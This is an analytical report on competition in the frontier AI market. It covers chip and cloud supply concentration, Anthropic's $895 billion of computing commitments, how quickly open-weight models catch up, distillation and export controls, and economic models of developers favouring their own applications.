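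Goldstein and Salib's argument is convincing for mathematics and much of programming, but less so for work that only a client can judge. An agent that drafted contracts for thousands of law firms could learn which clauses lawyers keep striking out, and an engineer would struggle to reproduce that in a virtual environment. Goldstein and Salib accept that user data could become important again but consider the evidence for this weak. Competition so far supports their view, since Anthropic overtook OpenAI among businesses even though ChatGPT has had far more users than any rival for years.

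Reinforcement learning lets a newcomer enter the market with fewer users, but entry still takes a lot of money because good environments require skilled engineers to build and a great deal of computing power to use.

### Chips and the companies behind them

Much of that money goes to industries that are far more concentrated than the AI model market. Akimitsu calculates the HHI for several steps in the supply of computing power. Like the earlier index for OpenRouter, these figures are minimums.

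| Step | What it contributes | Leading share | HHI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud | Rented data centres | Top three, 63% | 1,410 |
| Chip design software | Tools for laying out circuits | Top three, 74% | 2,030 |
| High-bandwidth memory | Fast memory beside the processor | Top firm, about 57% | 4,174 |
| Advanced packaging | Joins processor and memory | TSMC, 90% | 8,100 |
| Extreme-ultraviolet lithography | Prints the smallest circuits | ASML, 100% | about 10,000 |

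Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the memory. TSMC is a Taiwanese chip manufacturer, and ASML is a Dutch company whose machines no one else can supply.

A monopoly supplier does not necessarily make its customers' market less competitive. ASML has no obvious reason to want fewer chipmakers, and a higher price for its machines eventually raises every developer's costs. Akimitsu shows that the effect of a price rise depends on the input's share of total cost. If chips make up half of a developer's costs, a 20 per cent rise in their price adds 10 per cent to the total. Doubling the price of a mineral that makes up a thousandth of the cost adds only 0.1 per cent, so the serious danger with minerals is running out of them.

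Shortages can affect competition between developers much more than high prices do, because whoever reserved capacity first can grow while the others wait. Using several kinds of chip only partly protects a developer from shortages. Anthropic runs its models on chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, but TSMC packages most of the world's AI chips, so a problem there could disrupt the supply of several kinds at once.

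### Anthropic's $895 billion of commitments

Developers protect themselves by booking computing power years in advance. Anthropic has committed to spend $895.4 billion by 2045, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4B in data center commitments* (2026), which relays a *Fortune* report. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* (2026) lists the largest amounts by supplier: about $161 billion for equipment leases linked to the chip company Broadcom, $121 billion for Google, up to $120.5 billion for SpaceX's AI unit and $110 billion for Amazon. About $70 billion of the total is due within 12 months. OpenAI had announced more than $1 trillion of infrastructure obligations by November 2025, according to WTOP News' *Anthropic, Microsoft announce new AI data center projects* (2025).

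AI developers can save a lot of money by reserving computing capacity early. Anthropic usually reserves capacity 12 to 18 months ahead. When demand exceeded its supply in the third quarter of 2026, it bought $5 billion of short-term capacity at much higher prices. A newcomer with no reservations would have to pay those prices for all its capacity or wait for new data centres.

The contracts are also hard to get out of. An earlier draft of the filing listed at least $518 billion of commitments. For about 80 per cent of that, Anthropic either could not cancel or would have to pay whether or not it used the capacity, according to Reuters figures in IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026). Such terms could make a price war worse. Suppose $1.50 of the $2 inference cost in the earlier example is for capacity the developer has already committed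 to pay for. While some of that capacity is idle, serving another customer adds only 50 cents in costs, so any price above that is better than no sale. If several developers overestimated demand at the same time, prices could fall far below what they need to pay for their contracts.

Anthropic needs rapid revenue growth to meet its commitments to suppliers. Tom's Hardware estimates that the company's five deals with the largest stated amounts will cost an average of $103 billion a year once the suppliers deliver. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was equivalent to $68 billion a year.

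Suppliers are helping to finance these purchases. In one deal worth $63 billion, banks and the investment firm Blackstone will fund a new company that buys Broadcom's equipment and leases it to Anthropic. If Anthropic stops paying and the equipment sells for less than 72.5 per cent of the amount outstanding, Broadcom will make up the shortfall to that level. For example, if $40 billion were outstanding and the equipment sold for $20 billion, Broadcom would pay $9 billion and the lenders would lose $11 billion. This makes lending to Anthropic safer, but financial trouble at Anthropic would quickly spread to Broadcom, a major chip supplier.

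### Who can outbid whom

Microsoft, Alphabet (Google's parent company), Amazon and Meta have told investors to expect capital spending of more than $760 billion, according to Fat Tail Daily's *Off the Rails* (2026). Reich's *The Crash of 2026* (2026) puts planned AI investment for 2027 at $1.2 trillion for those four and Oracle, a software and cloud company. Most of the five can draw on profits from older businesses such as search, shopping and office software. Anthropic, which is five years old, had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and credit lines at the end of September, less than a fifth of what the first four companies expect to spend.

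Even the largest companies are under some financial strain, and smaller ones are under much more. *Will the AI Bubble Burst in the Face of the Working Class?*, an opinion piece in Common Dreams, reports that Alphabet's free cash flow was negative by $9.1 billion in its latest quarter. The same piece reports that CoreWeave, the largest of the "neoclouds" that borrow heavily to rent out AI chips, pays 16 per cent interest on long-term debt. In October, just after SpaceX borrowed $40 billion for chips, Musk wrote that debt markets had almost entirely closed to companies without substantial revenue from outside AI data centres, according to Freedom Bunker's *Gensler Warns AI Bubble Will Burst Before 2028* (2026).

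The cost of borrowing can matter as much as the price of the chips. A company that borrows $10 billion for chips and repays it over five years pays about $2.3 billion a year at 5 per cent interest. At 16 per cent it pays about $3.05 billion a year, nearly a third more for the same equipment. The few companies that can borrow cheaply could therefore outspend most newcomers even if Nvidia charged everyone the same price.

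Still, money alone has not decided who leads. Goldstein and Salib point out that in 2017 Google had the cash, the data centres and the research behind today's language models, but OpenAI and Anthropic later overtook it. Both relied partly on money from large technology companies.

### Shareholders, suppliers, resellers and rivals

Amazon and Google each own about a seventh of Anthropic. They also rent it computing power, resell Claude to their cloud customers and sell competing models, as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026) explains. Microsoft is in a similar position with the two leading developers, OpenAI and Anthropic. It held 27 per cent of OpenAI in late 2025, according to NDTV Profit's *Alphabet, Amazon Stakes In Anthropic Boost Profit By Billions*. A few weeks later it pledged up to $5 billion to Anthropic, which committed to buy $30 billion of Microsoft's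 cloud capacity, as Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Commits $30 Billion To Expand Azure Capacity* reported.

Suppose a bank buys $100 of Claude through Google's cloud and the model runs on Google's chips. At its average costs, Anthropic would spend about $15 on serving the bank and up to $19 on the reseller's fee, so Google could receive up to $34 as supplier and reseller. As a shareholder, Google would also have a claim on about $9 of the remaining $66 if Anthropic kept that money as profit. Google therefore loses much less when a customer buys Claude than when a customer buys ChatGPT on someone else's cloud.

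The FTC began examining the partnerships of Microsoft, Amazon and Google with OpenAI and Anthropic in January 2024, and its staff published a report a year later. *Antitrust Enforcement Can Deflate the AI Bubble Before the Public Pays* (Sharma, 2026) draws two concerns from that report: exchanging cloud services for shares ties promising developers to the companies they might otherwise displace, and it makes it harder for new cloud companies and independent developers to compete. Sharma goes further and argues that the arrangements only look like competition.

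Suppliers of computing power seem to have limited control over AI developers. In 2024 Korinek and Vipra worried that Microsoft, as OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider, could use its position to severely harm a rival. The exclusivity ended in 2025, and OpenAI has since signed large deals with other suppliers. Anthropic gives its strategic partners only minimal voting rights, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic's IPO filings* (2026), so Amazon and Google cannot outvote its management. SpaceX rents computing capacity to Anthropic even though its own model, Grok, competes with Claude. A supplier that refused such business would mostly lose the revenue to another supplier. The danger would be greater in a severe shortage, when a developer could not switch suppliers and a cloud company might serve its own models first.

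The shareholdings also expose the cloud companies to a fall in AI valuations. Sharma notes that Amazon's earnings for the first quarter of 2026 included $16.8 billion from its stake in Anthropic, although Amazon had sold none of the stake. A lower valuation would reduce later earnings in the same way.

### Who keeps the profit

Every company in the supply chain needs the others, so the largest profits tend to go to whichever is hardest to replace. AI Now Institute's *Heads I Win, Tails You Lose* argues that this favours the owners of cloud infrastructure, who are paid regardless of which developer succeeds. Anthropic's accounts partly support the argument. In the first half of 2026, the company spent 55 cents of each dollar of revenue on computing and about 19 cents on resellers and marketing. Some suppliers have also obtained favourable terms. Anthropic may pay Broadcom part of its rent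 in notes that carry 9 per cent interest. If Anthropic misses revenue targets, the rate rises to 13 per cent and Broadcom can convert the notes into shares at a 15 per cent discount.

But much of that computing was for research that Anthropic chose to do. The 85 cents it kept after serving costs shows that its customers pay well above the cost of running the model. If rivals' models became equally good while chips stayed scarce, the chip and cloud companies would probably capture that margin. If chips became plentiful while one model stayed well ahead, its developer would keep more of it.

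Competition among developers could leave customers with most of the gains. Goldstein and Salib imagine four developers that each have $10 trillion of annual revenue but whose profits are held to 1 per cent of it by competition. Each would earn $100 billion, roughly what the most profitable technology companies make today on far smaller sales. They concede that a monopolist elsewhere in the supply chain could take the gains instead.

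Persuasion's *An AI Crash Is a Real Possibility* describes the recent price cuts as a bet that the survivors of a price war will earn monopoly profits, as Google did in internet search. To earn those profits, the survivors would have to raise prices without attracting new competitors or losing customers to free models.

### Would a bust leave fewer companies?

Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, warns in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* (2026) that dominant firms could absorb their rivals after a bust like the railroads' unless regulators act first.

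American railroad companies built far ahead of demand in the early 1870s, largely with borrowed money, and many failed after the financial panic of 1873. J.P. Morgan's syndicate and other financiers reorganised bankrupt lines. By the early 1900s, seven groups controlled two-thirds of the country's track, according to Princeton CITP's *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns*. The AI boom may be larger relative to the economy. Prospect's *AI’s railroad to corruption* cites an estimate that American data-centre spending from 2025 to 2032 will equal 3.63 per cent of GDP a year, compared with 2.24 per cent for the railroads between 1870 and 1890.

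By late November 2026, chip stocks had fallen about 40 per cent from their June peak, and Anthropic's shares were trading below their initial price. Gary Gensler, a former head of the Securities and Exchange Commission, expects the large companies to survive a crash and the neoclouds to go bankrupt. The neoclouds' customers would then have fewer independent places to rent chips, and the surviving cloud companies could buy the bankrupt firms' equipment cheaply.

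A smaller shake-out has already happened among developers. In 2024 Microsoft hired the founders and most of the staff of Inflection AI and paid the company $650 million for a licence. Amazon and Google made similar deals with Adept and Character.ai. Korinek and Vipra think rising training costs played an important part in all three deals by reducing the number of developers the market could support.

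In the free-entry model, a crash need not reduce the number of developers. If S falls from 1,600 to 400 and F stays at 16, the number of firms falls from nine to four. But if cheap second-hand chips and lower salaries also reduce F to 4, the market still supports nine. Chips lose their value much faster than railway track, so these lower entry costs would not last long. Princeton CITP suggests that open-weight models could be a more lasting legacy, because a model people have already downloaded remains usable after its developer fails.

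Fixed contracts would hurt some developers more than others. Google could cut its AI budget and rely on advertising revenue. Anthropic's cash and credit cover about two years of payments at the current $70 billion a year. If its revenue stopped growing, it would still owe the payments and would have to renegotiate with Amazon and Google, which are among its largest creditors and already own more than a quarter of it. They might accept lower payments to keep a major customer in business, or ask for more shares in return.

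## How quickly rivals catch up with the best models

High training costs protect a leading developer only if its rivals have to pay them too. Followers usually pay less, because the leader has already found out what works and because training a model of a given quality gets cheaper over time. Customers can use closed models only through services their developers control. On most tests, the best open-weight models reach the scores of the best closed models two to ten months later.

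### How followers catch up

Some knowledge spreads through published research, or through the news that something is possible. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) describes how a small team of academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. Several other developers built similar models within months of OpenAI releasing o1, the first model to reason at length before answering.

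Staff take knowledge with them when they change employer. Researchers left Meta to found the French developer Mistral. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) credits Mistral's Mixtral model with moving open models towards GPT-4's level in late 2023. But higher pay often draws staff to the leading developers. A junior researcher earns about $350,000 a year at OpenAI or Anthropic and $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek.

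Followers can also buy training environments at a steep discount after the leading American developers have paid huge sums for them new, according to Interconnects, a newsletter on AI models.

In distillation, a follower sends a stronger model a large number of questions and trains its own model to give similar answers. DeepSeek used answers from its own R1 model to train smaller models whose weights Alibaba had published. One of these, with less than a fifth of R1's active parameters (the numbers a model uses to produce each word), scored 92.8 per cent on a set of mathematics problems, close to R1's 97.3. On difficult science questions it scored only 49.1 per cent, compared with R1's 71.5.

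Epoch AI guesses that distillation lets a follower come close to the leaders with several times less computing power, but probably not ten times less. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined. Epoch AI doubts that published papers and researchers changing employers do much to close such a gap, since leaders can also read followers' papers and hire their researchers.

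### What it costs to follow

Much of Goldstein and Salib's case against an AI monopoly is that rivals can follow the leader cheaply. They observe that doubling a model's performance takes several orders of magnitude more computing power. If it takes a thousand times more, a rival with a tenth of the leader's computing power would get about 79 per cent of the leader's performance. That might be enough for summarising emails but useless for work on a lease, where one missed clause could cost the client millions.

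They add that the cost of any given capability falls over time. If a model costs F to train today and that cost falls by a factor of r each year, a follower who waits t years pays:

cost of following = F / r^t

Goldstein and Salib use Epoch AI's estimate that training costs halve every eight months, which means they fall by a factor of about 2.8 each year. A follower could then match a $1 billion model for about $595 million after six months, or $354 million after a year. Waiting six months therefore saves only about 40 per cent, although Goldstein and Salib call following at that point "cheap".

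The estimate dates from 2024, and costs may be falling faster than it implies. OpenAI spent over $100 million training GPT-4, which it released in March 2023. In December 2024 DeepSeek released a better model, V3, trained for a little over $5 million. Those figures imply an r of about 5.5. At that rate, matching the $1 billion model would cost about $425 million after six months and $180 million after a year. But DeepSeek's figure leaves out the cost of the research that made V3 possible. Goldstein and Salib reply that anyone can now repeat the work for about $5 million. That is fair for methods DeepSeek has published, but a follower that has to rediscover a leader's secret methods must pay for experiments. MiniMax and Zhipu still use much more computing power for experiments than for final training runs.

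The leader also keeps improving its models. If leaders' training budgets keep tripling every year, staying t years behind costs F / (3r)^t, where F is the leader's current budget. With r at 2.8, a follower needs about 34 per cent of that budget to stay six months behind and 12 per cent to stay a year behind. A developer with a tenth of the leader's budget should therefore trail by about 13 months.

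Most estimates for 2026 put the actual lag at four to seven months. By the same formula, a follower should need between 29 and 49 per cent of the leader's budget to stay that close. Followers with a tenth of the leader's budget seem to get three to five times as much out of their computing power as the formula predicts. This rough calculation fits Epoch AI's guess about distillation.

### How long the lag is

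Epoch AI combines the results of many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model then available and found the most recent date on which the world's leading model was not significantly better. Because the scores are uncertain, Epoch AI recalculated them many times from random samples of the results. It counted an open model as having caught up with an earlier leader if the open model scored higher in at least 5 per cent of the recalculations.

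Open models lagged by four months on average, which is still Epoch AI's latest estimate for general ability. The test favors open models, and the lag would be six months if they had to score higher than the earlier leader. Epoch AI's previous estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses a different index and counts the days between a closed model first reaching a score and the release of an open model that matches it. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, was 64 days behind when its weights became public on 4 November. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, was 175 days behind when it was released in December.

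An open model's lag is smallest on release day and grows by a day every day until a better open model appears. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind by 3 December. If a new open model arrived every 90 days and was always 64 days behind at release, the average lag would be 109 days, or about three and a half months. Averaged this way, Raschka's result for Kimi is close to Epoch AI's.

Tests of particular skills mostly show longer lags. The table below includes results from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. It also includes estimates by the UK's AI Security Institute, reported in Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026), and by Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, reported in Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*.

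| Ability tested | Source of the estimate | Reported | Lag of the best open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| General ability | Epoch AI | May 2026 | 4 months |
| Length of task a model can finish | Mozilla | September 2026 | 4.4 months |
| Cyber skills | AI Security Institute | August 2026 | 4–7 months |
| Cyber skills | Epoch AI | October 2026 | 6–7 months |
| Visual and spatial reasoning | Epoch AI | September 2026 | about 7 months |

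It is unclear whether the lag is shrinking. The AI Security Institute put it at six to ten months for most of 2025, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. Cloutier and colleagues argue that open models catch up twice as fast in each new era of AI. Open models took 8.5 months to match the first reasoning model, 4.8 months to match Claude Opus 4.5, which began the era of agents, and six months to match its rival GPT-5.2. But only the 4.8-month figure is close to half of 8.5, and three eras are too few to establish a trend. Epoch AI's estimates of the lag rose slightly over roughly the same period.

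Public benchmarks probably understate the gap, because developers can train their models on similar problems. *How far behind are open models* compares 17 benchmarks and finds that open models lag by four to six months on the public ones but by eight to ten months on those with private questions. Developers can also choose flattering settings. In *On Kimi K3*, thezvi notes that Moonshot reported all of the model's scores at maximum effort, which uses far more tokens than is typical in tests of its closed rivals. thezvi guessed that Kimi K3 was about six months behind.

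The measured gap also depends heavily on the choice of tests. In September, the best open model was three points behind the best closed model on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a widely used ranking. By November the gap was 18 points, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat*. It grew partly because closed models improved, but also because Artificial Analysis had added tests on which Chinese models do worse, including one for made-up answers.

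### How often the lead changes hands

The lag of open models overstates how long a leader has the market to itself, because closed rivals are usually closer behind. By Epoch AI's scores, OpenAI led with GPT-5 in August 2025, and Google overtook it in November by about 3.5 points. OpenAI regained the lead in December, lost it to Google in February 2026 and took it back in March. After each of these later changes, the new leader was ahead by about one point or less, well within the margin of error.

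Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 held a narrow lead at the start of December. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that Fable leads the Artificial Analysis ranking only at its maximum setting and ties with its main rivals at a more reasonable setting. Cloutier and colleagues calculate that OpenAI and Anthropic have sped up their releases, from one model every 120 days on average in the previous era to one every 51 days in the era of agents.

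Epoch AI finds that every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the United States, and that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months. In July 2026 Kimi K3 became the first Chinese model to top Arena's coding leaderboard, but it did not lead on broader measures. The turnover in the lead is good evidence against one company pulling away from everyone, but much weaker evidence against a small group staying ahead together.

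### What a few months are worth

Even a short lead can earn a lot of money. More than 80 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in one quarter of 2026 came from models less than six months old, according to a Hürriyet Daily News report on the company's share-sale prospectus. The same share of its $17 billion third-quarter revenue would be at least $13.6 billion. In the first half of the year, Anthropic kept 66 cents of each dollar of revenue after serving costs, resellers and marketing. At that rate, its newest models would contribute about $9 billion a quarter towards research, salaries and profit.

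The figure shows that a developer cannot rely on revenue from an old model for long. It does not mean that Anthropic would have lost all that revenue without a lead, because many customers move from one Claude model to the next, and some would have stayed with the old one.

Falling prices also suggest that rivals catch up quickly. The investment research firm Morningstar estimates that the price of processing a fixed amount of text at a fixed level of performance fell from $17 at the end of 2024 to 50 cents in late 2026, halving every four or five months. A developer that stopped improving its models would soon have to sell them for a fraction of their original price, while most of its computing contracts stayed the same. Anthropic warns investors that differences between advanced models may narrow, and that its safety measures could slow its progress relative to less cautious competitors.

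### Why customers may stay anyway

A rival that matches a model's test scores may still fail to win that model's customers. Cloutier and colleagues found that Kimi K3 scored higher than Claude Fable 5 on their set of tests, yet they prefer Fable for daily work. They say this is because Anthropic has built better products around its model and because benchmarks are an imperfect guide to real tasks. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra matched Claude's best scores on many tests at a much lower price, but thezvi reports that most users' feedback was negative, partly because Astra often misinterpreted their requests.

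Small differences in reliability matter more in long tasks. Suppose an agent has to get 100 steps right in a row. If it succeeds at each step 99 per cent of the time, it will finish the task about 37 per cent of the time. At 98 per cent, it will finish only about 13 per cent of the time. A model that looks almost as good on short questions could therefore be far worse at tasks that take a day.

Switching also costs money, since a company may have to rewrite its instructions and test everything again. The OECD warns that security concerns could raise these costs further as agents become part of companies' computer systems. If a company spends $100,000 a month on one model and could save 40 per cent by moving to another, it would take almost four months to recover a switching cost of $150,000. If it expects its present supplier to cut prices or pull ahead again within three months, it is better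 off staying. Frequent changes of leader can therefore make customers less willing to switch.

However, businesses decide whether to pay for a closed model one type of work at a time, according to Mozilla's chief technology officer, Raffi Krikorian. Many already seem to send their easy work to cheap open models, so the leading developer may keep strong pricing power only on the hardest tasks.

Open models are inconvenient to run, even though their weights are free. The files for Kimi K3 take up about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla recommends running it on at least 64 AI chips, so most businesses would have to rent it from a hosting company. That should not reduce competition much, because any hosting company with enough chips can offer the same model.

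### What could lengthen the lag

Most of these estimates are backward-looking. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 distinguishes them from a forward-looking gap, the time a laggard will need to match today's best model. This gap matters more to a leader deciding whether to pay for another training run, and it could be longer if followers lose access to chips or to models they can copy.

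#### Unreleased models and secrecy

Leading developers have stronger models than the public can use. After it finished training GPT-4, OpenAI took 218 days to release it. Cloutier and colleagues assume that training of Anthropic's Mythos model ended in mid-February 2026, 114 days before the company released Fable. Raschka measures Kimi K3's lag at release as 95 days. Adding those 114 days would bring the lag to almost seven months, but that overstates the true difference because Moonshot also had to finish and test Kimi K3 before releasing it.

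A model that a company keeps internal earns nothing from ordinary customers, though it can help with the company's own research. Rivals also can't distil it. If leaders held back their best models for longer, the lag between public models could stay at four months while the real lag grew.

Secrecy about methods has so far delayed rivals by months rather than years, as the rapid copying of o1 suggests. Developers now also hide much of the reasoning their models produce before answering, which would be valuable training material for rivals. Tom's Hardware cites a report in The Information that DeepSeek is struggling with this.

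#### Measures against distillation

Anthropic has accused Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of training on Claude's outputs on an industrial scale. Critics reply that this practice, known as distillation, is a normal part of AI development. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* reports that they also consider Anthropic poorly placed to complain, after it paid $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over pirated books. In October 2026 Anthropic described how it had strengthened its defences against distillation.

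High prices alone will not stop distillation. Epoch AI reports that about 4 billion tokens are enough to distil DeepSeek-R1, and at $25 per million tokens they would cost only $100,000. A developer therefore has to identify and block suspicious customers without blocking honest ones who also send millions of requests.

Tom's Hardware suggests that tighter controls on chips and distillation could together lengthen Chinese models' lag to nine months. It gives no calculation, but the figure is plausible. The cost formula predicts a lag of about 13 months for a follower with a tenth of the leader's budget and no special help. Even if distillation were completely blocked, followers could still shorten that lag by buying training environments, hiring staff and reading papers.

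User data could also become more important again. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed developers could train their models continuously on feedback from users, which followers could not easily copy.

#### Export controls

American export controls limit the chips that Chinese developers can buy, but many have rented computing power in other Asian countries. The US Commerce Department recently tightened its rules on these rentals. Tom's Hardware cites reports that data centres in the region now have spare capacity and that Zhipu has delayed releases because it lacks advanced chips. These reports suggest that the rules are having an effect, but it is unclear how large it will be.

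Under the cost formula, halving a follower's computing power relative to the leader's adds about four months to its lag. Chinese chips will not close the gap in computing power quickly. Huawei's forthcoming Ascend 950DT can do 2 quadrillion low-precision calculations per second, while Nvidia's Rubin R200 can do 50 quadrillion when running models. Epoch AI thought in April that the gap between American and Chinese models was unlikely to narrow much within two or three years, but found later years harder to predict.

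Government controls can also hold back the leader. In summer 2026 a dispute with the White House over a security flaw led to export controls that took Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models offline for nearly three weeks. Several interruptions like that could erase a lead of only a few months.

#### An end to open releases

Followers publish their weights by choice, and some have changed their minds. Alibaba sells its larger Qwen 4 model only through an API. Google has not released a new series of its open Gemma models since April. Meta argued for open models in 2024 and later moved towards closed ones, though it has said it will eventually offer open versions. By contrast, Baidu, a Chinese search company, opened its models after DeepSeek's success. Amazon's release of Ergo shows that large American companies still see some advantage in giving models away.

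Governments could also restrict open releases. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, led an open letter in 2026 that urged the US government not to restrict them. Google and OpenAI signed it, but Anthropic did not. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says the company has never called for a ban and describes less capable open models as a public good.

If Moonshot and its peers stopped publishing weights, they could still compete with Anthropic and OpenAI by selling access to their models. But customers could no longer run new models themselves or choose among hosting companies, and each developer could raise its price without being undercut by free copies of its own model. Open models already downloaded would keep working, but would fall further behind with each new closed release.

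## How control of a model can be used against companies that depend on it

Application companies are some of a frontier developer's best customers. *The Inference Bottleneck* (Besanson, 2026) attributes about 80 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in early 2026 to business customers and the API. When a legal or coding application wins a client, the developer behind it sells more tokens without having to find the client, train its staff or answer its complaints. A developer that drove such companies out of business would lose that revenue and have to win their clients back one at a time with its own product.

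### The one-monopoly-profit argument

Scholars associated with the University of Chicago generalised this observation. They argued that a company with a monopoly over an input gains nothing by also monopolising the product made from it, because final customers will pay only one monopoly profit and the company can already collect all of it through the price of the input.

In the earlier lease-review example, each review costs $20 to run, and law firms buy 100 reviews minus one for each dollar of the price. Suppose many application companies compete so hard that they add no margin. The developer charges them $60 a review, they charge law firms the same, and the developer earns $40 on each of 40 reviews, or $1,600. If it shut them out and sold its own application, its best price would still be $60 and its profit still $1,600.

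The developer would earn less by replacing the application companies than by supplying them if they were better at the job. Suppose their templates and checks make each review worth $10 more to law firms. The developer could supply them, charge $65, sell 45 reviews and earn $2,025, which is $425 more than it would earn by replacing them.

A developer has a better reason to enter when the application company has a monopoly of its own. In that version of the example, the two companies together earned $1,200, while a single owner would earn $1,600 while charging law firms less. The difference arises because each company adds its own monopoly margin, a problem economists call double marginalisation. Removing the second margin is the main efficiency argument for vertical integration.

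### Where the argument fails

The Chicago argument assumes that the developer can charge the full monopoly price for its model. That is difficult when a token has the same list price whether the model checks a merger agreement or a school essay. A developer with its own legal application can charge lawyers more than students, but only if lawyers can't buy the same service for less from an application company that pays the list price. The developer therefore has a reason to make that company's product worse.

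The economists Patrick Rey and Jean Tirole have described another problem with private discounts. Once one application company has agreed to a high price, the developer is tempted to sell more by offering that company's competitor a lower one. Application companies expect this, so they refuse to pay the full monopoly price. A developer that sells only its own application avoids the problem.

A developer might also give up some API revenue now to stop a customer from becoming a rival supplier later. The coding application Cursor began by reselling other companies' models, then built its own, Composer 2, on Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.5, according to UA.News' *Coding platform Cursor considers phasing out Chinese AI models*.

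An AI developer can foreclose rivals while still selling them access to its model. The economists Steven Salop and David Scheffman showed in 1983 that a company can profit by raising its rivals' costs. An AI developer could do this by answering rivals' requests more slowly, limiting how many they can send, accepting only shorter documents or giving them new features late.

Application companies can also lose business even when nobody discriminates against them. Zhang and Zhang describe a "Wrapper Trap", in which general models improve until they can do what an application's software used to do. If a model can plan a lease review by itself, clients have less reason to pay for software that breaks the review into steps. Falling profits among application companies are therefore weak evidence of foreclosure.

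### Besanson's model of worse service

Besanson works out when a supplier would profit from giving rivals worse service. One supplier sells access to its AI model and also owns an application. Several identical rivals can build applications on the same model. The supplier first sets the API price and the quality of service for itself and for the rivals. The rivals see these terms and decide whether to enter. Those that enter choose how much effort to put into their products and what to charge, and then clients choose an application.

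The quality of an application is:

Q = αq + (1 − α)e

Here q is the quality of service the application gets from the AI model, on a scale from 0 to 1. It covers speed, reliability, document length and features. e is the application company's own effort, and α is the share of the application's quality that depends on the AI model. Clients weigh quality against price but also have their own tastes, so a better application wins more clients but not all of them.

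The supplier gives rivals worse service than its own application when:

α · m · s_U · [(1 − s_U) + s] > p · ρ · η / q

The values in this table are hypothetical.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| α | Share of quality that depends on the AI model | 0.6 |
| s_U | Market share of the supplier's application | 0.3 |
| s | Market share of each rival | 0.1 |
| m | Supplier's margin on its application, 1/(1 − s_U) | 1.43 |
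| p | API price each active rival pays | 0.2 |
| ρ | Probability that a rival enters | 0.8 |
| η | Percentage rise in ρ when service improves by 1 per cent | 0.8 |
| q | Quality of service for rivals | about 0.70 |

The left side of the condition is the amount the supplier's application gains when it gets better service and a rival gets worse service. The right side is the API revenue the supplier loses because worse service keeps some rivals away. Better service also costs more to provide, and the parameter γ sets how much more. If γ is 0.2245, the supplier earns most by giving its own application a service level of about 0.80 and rivals about 0.70. The left side is then 0.206 and the right side 0.183, so the condition holds.

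The 0.10 gap in service directly makes rivals' applications 0.06 worse. The rivals then lose some clients, which makes further work on their products less worthwhile, so they also put in less effort.

The supplier's incentive to worsen rivals' service disappears when η is above about 1.03. At 1.2, for example, worse service would drive away too many paying rivals. A lower API price strengthens the incentive. If the price fell from 0.2 to 0.1 and nothing else changed, the supplier would have less revenue to lose and would cut rivals' service to about 0.48. Cheaper tokens could therefore make discrimination more attractive. But if competition between models caused the price cut, rivals could also leave more easily, so η would be higher.

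Besanson's economic model has only one supplier, so the parameter η represents everything a rival might do, including switching to another developer. Each rival in the model also pays a flat fee for access. In practice, developers usually charge by the token, so they lose API revenue whenever a rival's application loses a client, which weakens their incentive to discriminate.

Besanson assumes several of the most important parameters, including α and η, instead of estimating them from data. The resulting scores for individual companies deserve little weight. Google's score is the highest, with a gap of 0.27. That gap is supposed to be reproducible from the published values, but with those values the formula gives a gap of less than 0.05 whatever Google's market share.

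A better test would be to send identical requests through a developer's own product and its API at the same time of day, then compare speed and errors. Besanson found no systematic public measurements of this kind as of April 2026, and no public evidence that Anthropic gave its coding tool, Claude Code, better service than competing tools built on Claude.

### When integration helps users

Integration can also tie an application to the wrong AI model. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies this risk over two periods. An application company starts with an established developer's model, the only one available, and in the second period a newcomer offers another. Experience with the first model makes it cheaper to keep adapting, but anything the established developer has published about it makes the newcomer's model easier to adopt.

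If the established developer and the application company merge, the fee between them disappears, so the merged company invests more in the application. But in the main version of the analysis, the merged company can't use the newcomer's model.

With the values Xu and colleagues use for their charts, and no benefit from experience, the merger doubles investment in the first period, from about 3.1 to 6.25. Investment stays at 6.25 in the second period, but would have been about 14.1 if the application company had stayed independent and switched models. Users are worse off overall, and would gain from the merger only if one period's experience cut the cost of adapting the first model by a little more than half.

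These values assume the newcomer benefits greatly from what the established developer publishes. Closed developers such as Anthropic publish much less, so their customers would probably lose less from a merger. The harm is also smaller if the merged company can still use rival models for some of its work.

### Claude Mythos and restricted release

Withholding a model altogether is a cruder way to favour some companies over others. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a frontier model it did not plan to release to the public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names 11 outside partners that received access, including Google, Microsoft, Apple, JPMorganChase and the security company CrowdStrike. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software also received access.

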